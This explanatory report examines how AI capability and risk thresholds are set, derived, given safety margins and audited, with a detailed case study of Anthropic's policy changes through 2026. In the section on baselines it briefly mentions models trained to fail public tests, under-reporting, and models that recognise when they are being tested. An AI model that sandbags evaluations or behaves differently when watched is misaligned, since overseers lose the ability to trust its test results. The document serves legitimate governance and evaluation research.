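Estimating the probability of a disaster is a separate task from deciding what probability to tolerate. Scientists and developers have the best information for the estimate. For the decision, Koessler and colleagues list trade-offs that expertise can't settle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing a risk, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. A developer gets much of the benefit from a release and bears little of the harm, so even an honest developer will tend to tolerate too much risk. This is a good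 reason for elected governments, or regulators answerable to them, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The public was involved to varying degrees in setting the older targets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for comments on its goals and tried them out for two years before adopting them. The British limits followed a public inquiry, and the Executive invited comments on the first version. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target came from regulators and engineers and appears in technical guidance that few passengers have heard of.

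Under US AI laws so far, legislators have chosen the size of the harm, while developers choose the capability thresholds and, in effect, the acceptable probability. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the government checks their claims. The state can penalise a developer for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own framework. But a developer that openly tolerated a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, and stayed within that limit, would be hard to penalise.

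The main defence of this arrangement is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, argues that this makes transparency the right starting point. This is a strong argument against writing test scores or particular safeguards into law, but a much weaker one against setting a tolerated risk, because the number of deaths a society will accept, and how often, doesn't change when a new model comes out. Britain's limits have lasted more than 30 years while the industries they cover changed a great deal.

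Aviation regulators put a number on "extremely improbable" in guidance, and New York could try the same with "material" without passing a new law. Cooley notes that the amended RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, and that California's law has no similar provision. Whether the office's power extends to defining a tolerated probability is untested. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars will therefore stay the same unless legislators change them.

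## How a threshold could be derived

Once a government or company has decided how much risk to tolerate, it can work backwards from that figure to a cutoff on a test. Koessler and colleagues propose that a developer state a risk threshold, build a risk model of the ways an AI system could lead to harm, and use the model to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer then mostly tests for the capability instead of estimating the risk again for every release.

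They prefer this indirect route because risk estimates are still so unreliable, but they would keep the estimates as a second check in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date. If an estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release wouldn't automatically stop.

In 2024, developers seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. This can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be, for example when the people who would misuse a model have no access to it.

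### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten groups a year try to make and use a particular weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one per century. Suppose the government will tolerate at most 0.01 more successful attacks a year because of AI. The total can then rise to 0.02, so a model can at most double each group's chance of success, which puts the capability threshold at an uplift of 2 times.

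If only two groups a year try, the expected number without AI is 0.002. The same tolerance allows a total of 0.012, six times as many, so the threshold is 6 times. In general:

maximum uplift = 1 + tolerated increase / (attempts × success rate without AI)

| Attempts per year | Success rate without AI | Expected attacks per year without AI | Maximum uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2 |
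| 2 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 11 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A rarer threat allows a larger ratio because the tolerance is a number of additional attacks, and multiplying a very low rate by six adds few attacks. For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues want developers to state increases in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The formula can also be used to calculate the tolerance that a given ratio implies. If Anthropic's cutoff of 2.8 times is read as a real-world uplift, it would mean tolerating an increase of 1.8 times the existing rate of attacks, whatever that rate is.

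Halving the number of attempts has the same effect on the threshold as halving the success rate or doubling the tolerance, but some of these numbers are easier to know than others. Whoever chooses the tolerance can state it exactly. Intelligence agencies may be able to count attempts roughly. The success rate without AI is the hardest to estimate, because there are hardly any successes to count. If the records covered 500 attempts and all had failed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. With ten attempts a year, a rate of 0.6% would lower the threshold from 2 times to 1.17 times.

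If the number of attempts stays the same, the success rate is therefore the assumption that matters most. But a model may also encourage more people to try. Doubling the attempts from ten to twenty would use up the whole tolerance, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

The threshold also depends on how many dangers the tolerance has to cover. American regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is about the sum of the old limits. If the 0.01 in the example had to cover five similar weapons, each would get 0.002, and the threshold for ten attempts would fall from 2 times to 1.2 times.

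Safeguards raise the threshold. If they prevent the model from helping in nine attempts out of ten, only one attempt a year gets any uplift, and the tolerance allows an uplift of 11 times. A developer could require no safeguards to release a model with an uplift below 2 times, safeguards at least this good between 2 and 11 times, and better ones above that.

The remaining step is to convert the uplift into a test score. If trials with several models showed that uplift reached 2x at a score of about 60%, that score would be the estimated danger point. Such trials are expensive and sometimes impossible, so researchers have turned to expert judgment.

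### Risk models built from expert estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of hacking, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best unit. They followed six steps, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in general form:

1. Choose a set of representative attacks.
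2. Break each attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose tests that could indicate how much an AI model would help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given test task.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

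Multiplying the four quantities in step 2 gives the expected damage per year. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. For ransomware aimed at a small or medium-sized company, the starting estimates were 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for spreading through the network, 80% for deploying the ransomware and about 30% for getting paid. Together these give a success rate of about 3%.

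Because the six chances are multiplied together, a model that raised each one by a tenth (from 60% to 66%, for example) would raise the overall success rate by 77%. An expert who overestimated each chance by a tenth would also overestimate the overall rate by 77%.

For the fifth step, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every quantity, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in an online workshop, then estimated again on their own. The ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each person, because it had ten quantities and five test tasks for each. Each run of the simulation drew values from one expert's ranges and multiplied them, and repeated runs produced a range of possible damage.

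The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and the disagreement grew as the test tasks got harder. Some thought technical skill was not the main barrier to becoming a ransomware criminal. LockBit, a ransomware group, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which no AI model can supply. Others expected newcomers to manage without a group by using old, published ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that was good at programming would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

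An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues checked this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with their distance from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends training experts to estimate probabilities, which might have helped.

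Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine risk models, the one for ransomware. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security specialist, and one human expert reviewed the results. On the ransomware model, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk from AI could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with Claude's, which would be enough to move a result from well below a threshold to well above it.

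In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two they reduced it, partly because Claude often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates, which had included a small chance of very large values. This change in the ranges lowered the average even when Claude's best guess had barely changed.

The link from test to risk is also rough. On a test of 47 real software flaws, the best AI agent found five, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. It found the 41st flaw but missed the 1st, so a single level of ability can't describe its results accurately. Murray and colleagues needed a single level, so they added up the ranks and treated the agent as able to find every flaw up to the 14th.

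They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the size of the disagreements supports that advice. The models are more useful for showing which estimates a capability threshold depends on. To derive a threshold, a developer could run a risk model at each level of the test and find where the added damage exceeds the tolerance, then repeat this with each expert's estimates to see how much the threshold changes.

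In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare these scenarios with a second approach that several of them had proposed, which uses a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes in which each item's probability depends on the items leading to it. Murray and colleagues use such networks for single attacks. Jackson and colleagues would include a wider set of causes, such as the strength of defences, and calculate the chance that the overall risk passes a threshold. The drawback is that the number of estimates grows quickly as causes are added. An item with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination.

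### Sizing the margin

Acting only when a model reaches the danger point is too late, even if that point is well derived. The measured score may be too low by chance, the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, and the next model may already be more capable by the time anyone tests it. The threshold needs a separate margin for each of these.

If the invented test with a danger point of 60% has 100 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points from chance alone. The allowance for weak elicitation can come from past score increases achieved by using the same model better, and the allowance for growth can come from past increases achieved by newer models.

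| Source of error | Average shortfall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | 0 points | 4.9 points |
| Weak elicitation | 10 points | 4 points |
| Growth before the next test | 6 points | 3 points |
| Combined | 16 points | 7 points |

The average shortfalls simply add up. The standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, if the errors are independent. To keep the chance of missing the danger point to about 5%, the developer has to act at:

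60 − 16 − (1.645 × 7) ≈ 32%

Calculating a separate 5% allowance for each of the three errors and adding them would give a stricter cutoff of 24%. That would be too cautious if the errors are independent, but they may not be. For example, better software for running models can show that elicitation in the last test was weak and also speed up growth before the next one.

Separating the errors shows which is worth reducing. Using 400 questions instead of 100 would raise the cutoff only from 32% to about 35%. Testing twice as often would raise it to about 36%, if that halved both growth figures. Better elicitation could raise the cutoff more than either change, because imperfect elicitation accounts for most of the average shortfall.

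For some measurements, the margin needs to be a ratio instead of a number of points. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every three and a half months, it grows 3.3-fold in six months. A developer that tests every six months and is worried about eight-hour tasks would have to act when models can complete tasks of about two and a half hours, before any allowance for noise or elicitation.

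### Anthropic's intervals and the EU's margins

Anthropic once used fixed intervals of this kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full round of testing if a new model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more operations. A model has four times as much if it performs as well as the older model would have with four times the training compute.

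Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no better way to measure improvements made after the main training run. It did not explain there why it chose a period of six months or a multiple of four. It planned to include some headroom for improvements after testing, such as those a thief might make to a stolen model, but said these effects were very difficult to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

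That discretion is sensible, but an alert threshold like Google DeepMind's could have served the same purpose. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so if a score rises by 5 points per doubling, the allowance for growth is 10 points. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for developers to adapt, suggests testing at every doubling, which would halve the allowance, but it gives no reason for choosing a factor of two either.

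Anthropic admitted in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, that its system of safety levels involved "building the airplane while flying it". That is a fair excuse for a provisional number, but a weaker one for not explaining how the company arrived at it, since even a guess has some reasoning behind it that later evidence could correct. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the 2025 policy with what it called a "comprehensive rewrite", according to a copy of its update log on Longterm Wiki.

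The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires safety margins. METR based its sample policy mainly on the code's third draft. It says a margin should cover weak elicitation, general uncertainty, the inaccuracy of similar assessments in the past, and improvements after release, a list close to the three errors above. If a developer can calibrate a test well, METR's sample expresses the margin as a number based on the past accuracy of such tests. Otherwise the margin can be qualitative, such as extra effort on elicitation. The sample gives no minimum size for the margin.

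In the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use at least "the state of the art". Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what the state of the art in risk modelling is. Two developers could therefore both follow the code even if one used a margin of 5 points and the other a margin of 30.

### Uncertain estimates and false precision

Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating AI risk as the main argument against risk thresholds. Past incidents are scarce, and the relevant knowledge is divided between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and weak points in society. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus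 to form.

In the worked example, a success rate between 0.01% and 1% puts the threshold between 11 times and 1.1 times. That range is too wide to decide whether an uplift of 3 times is acceptable. It does settle clearer cases, because at every rate in the range an uplift of 20 times is too high and one of 1.05 times is acceptable. Every release involves accepting some risk anyway, which is a good reason to make the estimate but doesn't make it accurate. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them.

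A precise figure can also make a guess look like a measurement. When the ransomware model used the human experts' answers, the average damage with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few extreme outcomes pulled it up. Neither the average nor the typical outcome would show this on its own. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

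A company that wants to release a model can also exploit the uncertainty by choosing convenient assumptions. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about different stages of an attack, so that no one person can easily manipulate the overall risk estimate. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps with acquiring the pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it.

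Murray and colleagues argue for precise figures because experts can see exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a word like "significant". The argument about LockBit's deposit supports this. It turned a vague dispute about whether AI helps criminals into a question about how gangs recruit, which researchers can investigate. The benefit depends on publishing the assumptions along with the result. If a company published only "2 times", the figure would look precise, but experts couldn't scrutinize the assumptions behind it.

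### Which baseline, and whose tests

For risks that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, meaning the increase that AI causes. That increase depends on the starting point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society would expect 0.010 attacks a year without AI, 0.018 with the models already available, and 0.026 after a new release. The increase is 0.016 compared with no AI, which is above the tolerance of 0.01, but the new model passes if it is compared with existing models, because it adds 0.008. Comparing each release only with existing models therefore allows risk creep.

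A company might even count models that its rivals are about to release. If a rival's model would soon raise the number to 0.026 anyway, the company could argue that its own model adds nothing, and the rival could argue the same. Koessler and colleagues warn that each could then behave recklessly because it expects the other to.

A baseline fixed at a time before AI was widely available avoids this, but is getting harder to measure. Murray and colleagues could draw on incident data from the last two or three years before attackers adopted AI widely. Jackson and colleagues expect such data to become scarce as attackers come to use AI in ways outsiders can't see. Researchers would then have to recruit people for trials with and without a model.

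Another solution is to limit the total instead of the increase, for example to 0.02 attacks a year from all causes. This stops small increases from accumulating. But one careless company could use up the allowance for everyone, so a regulator would have to divide it among developers.

Whatever the baseline, a developer that wants a low score could train its model to fail the kinds of question in a public test while leaving closely related knowledge intact. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop of 22 experts, where participants raised concerns about the gaming of tests, under-reporting, and models that recognise when they are being tested.

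The participants wanted tests tailored to particular risk scenarios. They also welcomed more open-ended tests, such as the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. Developers would find these harder to train against, because a model can succeed in many ways. Keeping test questions private would help too. None of this protects the risk model itself, because a company that can't lower a test score may still be able to lower its estimate of the number of attackers.

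### Fixed lines and judgment

That weakness is the best argument for a crude fixed threshold. A rule such as "no release above 50% on this test without stronger safeguards" may rest on a guess, but it has few assumptions for a company to adjust, and anyone can see whether a score is above 50%. It will be too strict for some models and too lax for others. As with a misuse monitor, how much that matters depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

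Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit a weapon outright instead of managing its risk. They also describe a proposal by Touzet and colleagues to combine the two approaches, with firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events and probability estimates for everything else. This division seems sensible, because risk models are most useful where there is data to put into them, and there is least data on the worst events.

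CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code requires companies to define their criteria before they decide on a release. The code shares this advantage with a fixed threshold, but a company could still choose a lax criterion at the start.

The case for qualitative judgment is that no single score captures what matters. METR's sample policy notes that there is no clear link between scores on public tests of hacking or biology and the ability to cause real harm. If so, a formula based on those scores can produce a precise but useless cutoff. Specialists who spend days with a model may notice that it fails at the step that stops most attackers, or that it has started to succeed there.

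Experts can combine a derived threshold with their own judgment if they are free to overrule it. Choosing a stricter threshold needs little justification, but choosing a looser one needs more care. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too high, if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. AI risk estimates are so uncertain that a company could use this exception to justify almost any threshold, unless it also has to publish the estimate it set aside and explain why.

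## How a threshold could be audited

A company that keeps no record of how it chose a number can justify almost any number afterwards. An auditor would need to see dated drafts, the memo or minutes that approved the threshold, the data behind it and a log of later changes. The auditor could then answer eight questions with yes, no or not disclosed. Did the developer or regulator:

1. name who chose the number, and when?
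2. list the alternatives it considered, and why it rejected them?
3. give evidence that connects the number to a harm?
4. estimate the measurement error and set a margin for it?
5. fix the number before it knew the results?
6. state in advance what it would do when a model reached the number?
7. report what happened when a model reached it?
8. record every later change, with a reason?

Auditors should not treat "not disclosed" more leniently than "no", because that would reward companies for keeping quiet. Outsiders know of four ways in which Anthropic fell short of its own policy only because the company listed them in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, for example, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques such as letting the model reason step by step.

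### Scores for written policies

Most outside assessments have graded what companies promise in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria derived from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Two researchers gave the initial scores, two others reviewed them, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

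Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |

The last column shows the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice found anywhere for each criterion. Risk analysis has the lowest score in that column, at 28%, although risk identification has a slightly lower median. The 28% looks like a mistake, because it equals OpenAI's own score even though the Emirati company G42 scored 90% on a criterion about protecting models from theft and OpenAI scored 10%. The true combined figure must be higher, so risk analysis may not lag as far behind as it appears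 to in the table.

The detailed findings on thresholds don't depend on that figure. No company stated a tolerated risk as a combination of harm and probability, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also write that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI had set a limit of 1 in 20, which it has since removed.

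These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did or whether their numbers were sound. A company could score well with a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. The paper discloses that the team's employer, SaferAI, helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

Two companies changed their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that both had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially faster AI progress than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". In the next version it removed the example and the dates, leaving "historical rates". It also replaced a promise to update its safety arguments with a statement that it may do so if necessary. xAI dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards and said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.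 Outsiders can't tell whether the companies had good reasons for these changes or kept the stricter practice internally.

The Future of Life Institute compared companies' frameworks with the EU's code of practice, which asks companies to justify their thresholds. It found that neither Anthropic, in its May 2025 policy, nor OpenAI had said how it defined its thresholds. Anthropic had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. It kept a list of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but shared the list only with selected organisations.

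### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to audit over time because the company publishes old versions and gives a reason for most changes. The table lists changes that affected a number, a margin or the action that followed.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold | The science of testing could not support a precise buffer |
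| October 2024 | Allowed six months of improvements between full tests instead of three | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead | Thresholds do not come grouped in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard | The main threats did not depend on a few employees stealing a model |
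| February 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable | One company cannot keep overall risk low if its rivals do not |

An auditor needs the company's test records as well as its changelog, as Anthropic's sixfold buffer shows. With a full test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the buffer would have left a factor of 1.5 to spare. But one of the four lapses that Anthropic admitted in 2024 was that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer. It then removed the requirement. The admission makes its reason for doing so more believable, but Anthropic replaced the number with "informal estimates", which nobody can check in the same way.

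An auditor could also check whether a company changed a standard shortly before having to meet it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. The change may well have been right despite its timing.

The February 2026 rewrite drew the most criticism. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave a second reason for dropping the pause. Reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards, which gave the company an incentive not to admit reaching one. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They also point out that the old promise had an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", but from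 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the lost commitment in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. Both the honesty argument and the flexibility argument have some force. But competition from less careful companies was no surprise in 2026, and an auditor would ask why it had not counted against making the promise in 2023.

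### Four versions of one threshold

The threshold for AI-driven research changed three times in 2026, and the dates matter as much as the wording.

On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to confidently rule out that its models had reached the existing threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. As a precaution, it published an extra report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

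On 2 April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. The original wording fits that reading better. But the choice mattered because Anthropic's research staff had just estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. By that estimate, the company would already have passed a threshold based on researcher productivity.

The third change took effect on 8 July. The pace of progress in AI capabilities must now be double both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and would now have slowed to 5 for other reasons, but AI tools keep the rate at 10. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because progress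 might simply continue at the same rate.

That is a sensible reason, but each of the three changes either raised the threshold or settled a doubt in favour of "not reached". Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the last change. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

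Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the July wording covers both expected and observed progress.

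| Question | Answer for the doubling threshold |
|---|---|
| Who chose it, and when? | Yes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them, and every version has a date |
| Alternatives? | Not disclosed. Anthropic explains why it rejected researcher productivity, but not why the factor is 2 instead of 1.5 or 3 |
| Evidence of harm? | Not disclosed. The policy describes the danger in words and doesn't connect it to a factor of 2 |
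| Error and margin? | Not disclosed. The policy contains neither |
| Fixed before results? | No. Anthropic reworded it twice while already using it to judge models |
| Action stated in advance? | Yes, though much of it consists of goals, not firm commitments |
| Outcome reported? | Yes, in a securities filing |
| Changes recorded with reasons? | Yes |

Anthropic therefore does well on the history of the threshold and badly on the basis for the number. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The threshold does not by itself require a pause, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current when it updated its policy page two days later. An auditor could record the pause but would have no numerical criterion for when it should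 end.

### Who can check now

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes to Anthropic's thresholds since the previous report. Such reports can also reveal failures that no outsider would have found. In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap in the biology filters on contractors' chats, which had lasted 11 months, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

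Anthropic's July policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the doubling threshold and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its November decision on future models, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies yet. The reviewer receives a nearly complete version of the report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish criticism of both the report and the redactions.

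The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, provides a second route. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval to go ahead when its case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. In other cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and then inform the Trust. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review as of August, and thought it should request one next time.

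METR reviewed Anthropic's February report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both is good practice because otherwise readers would see only the corrected argument. A weakness is that the process is slow. METR's review of the August report appeared 16 weeks after the date it assessed, when Anthropic had already released newer models.

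*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have begun to work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see a threshold before the company tests a model against it, which a reviewer of a finished report cannot do. But they are there by invitation, and companies can decline outside evaluation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

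The European Commission can investigate without a company's invitation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to require answers to all eight questions. It has to protect trade secrets, so the public might learn only the outcome, and it is less clear whether its powers cover models that a company uses only internally.

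### Who should decide that a model has crossed

Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei has since proposed legislation that includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. The case for an independent decision is that a company that faces consequences for crossing a threshold has an incentive not to notice that it has crossed it. Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting its policy.

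The main practical objection to independent audits is that few organisations have the expertise to do them. Anthropic calls its own external reviews an experiment because no established bodies or procedures exist for them. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such bodies by committing to work with them. Independent review also doesn't remove uncertainty. METR had unusual access and still concluded only that a threshold crossing was "plausible".

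A rule about the burden of proof would help with this. METR's finding would have triggered the safeguards for the July models if a model counted as having crossed the threshold unless an independent reviewer could rule it out, but not if the reviewer had to prove the crossing. Putting the burden on the company makes more sense for severe and irreversible harms, though it would sometimes mean applying safeguards to a harmless model. The independent body would also need a definition that the company can't reword during an assessment.

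Intermediate warning levels would make each decision less drastic. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. It had one such threshold, for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, until the February rewrite removed it. Anthropic had promised that when a model reached that level, it would explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models.

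A warning at 1.5 times the normal pace of progress would be of little use, because estimates of the pace are too rough to detect even a doubling reliably. The share of research that AI leads, for example, would be easier to track. A company could promise an outside review at 25% and a limit on unsupervised research at 50%. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% in August 2026, so the warning would have come by then. These percentages are also conventions, and the company rates its own work, but a wrong warning level would only lead to an unnecessary review. With too many levels, people would again stop taking the alarms seriously.

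### Checking a secret number

Some secrecy protects the public. Anthropic's list of worrying abilities or a detailed grading rubric could guide an attacker. Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in October 2026, Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore learned METR's main result, which AP (2026) reported as development about twice as fast as a year earlier, but not most of the evidence METR found most informative. Faster progress at other developers is also a safety concern, but this reason for secrecy deserves closer checking because it also serves Anthropic's interests.

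A cleared reviewer can check a secret number without publishing it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what readers were missing. The reviewer should be free to disclose whether the missing parts affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the missing parts did not affect its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. For its October assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

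The same reviewer could publish answers to the eight questions. An answer such as "Yes, the company set a margin, and the score was below the cutoff by more than that margin" reveals nothing about pathogens. The reviewer could also recalculate the result from the raw data and report how much the verdict depends on disputed assumptions.

A company could prove that it fixed a secret number in advance by writing the number in a document and publishing the document's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. After the test, the reviewer would read the document and check that its hash matches the published one. The document should also include a long random string, because otherwise an outsider could find a percentage by hashing every number from 0 to 100. This costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about the threat. It shows only that the number is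 the same as before the test, so the reviewer would still have to judge whether it was a good one.
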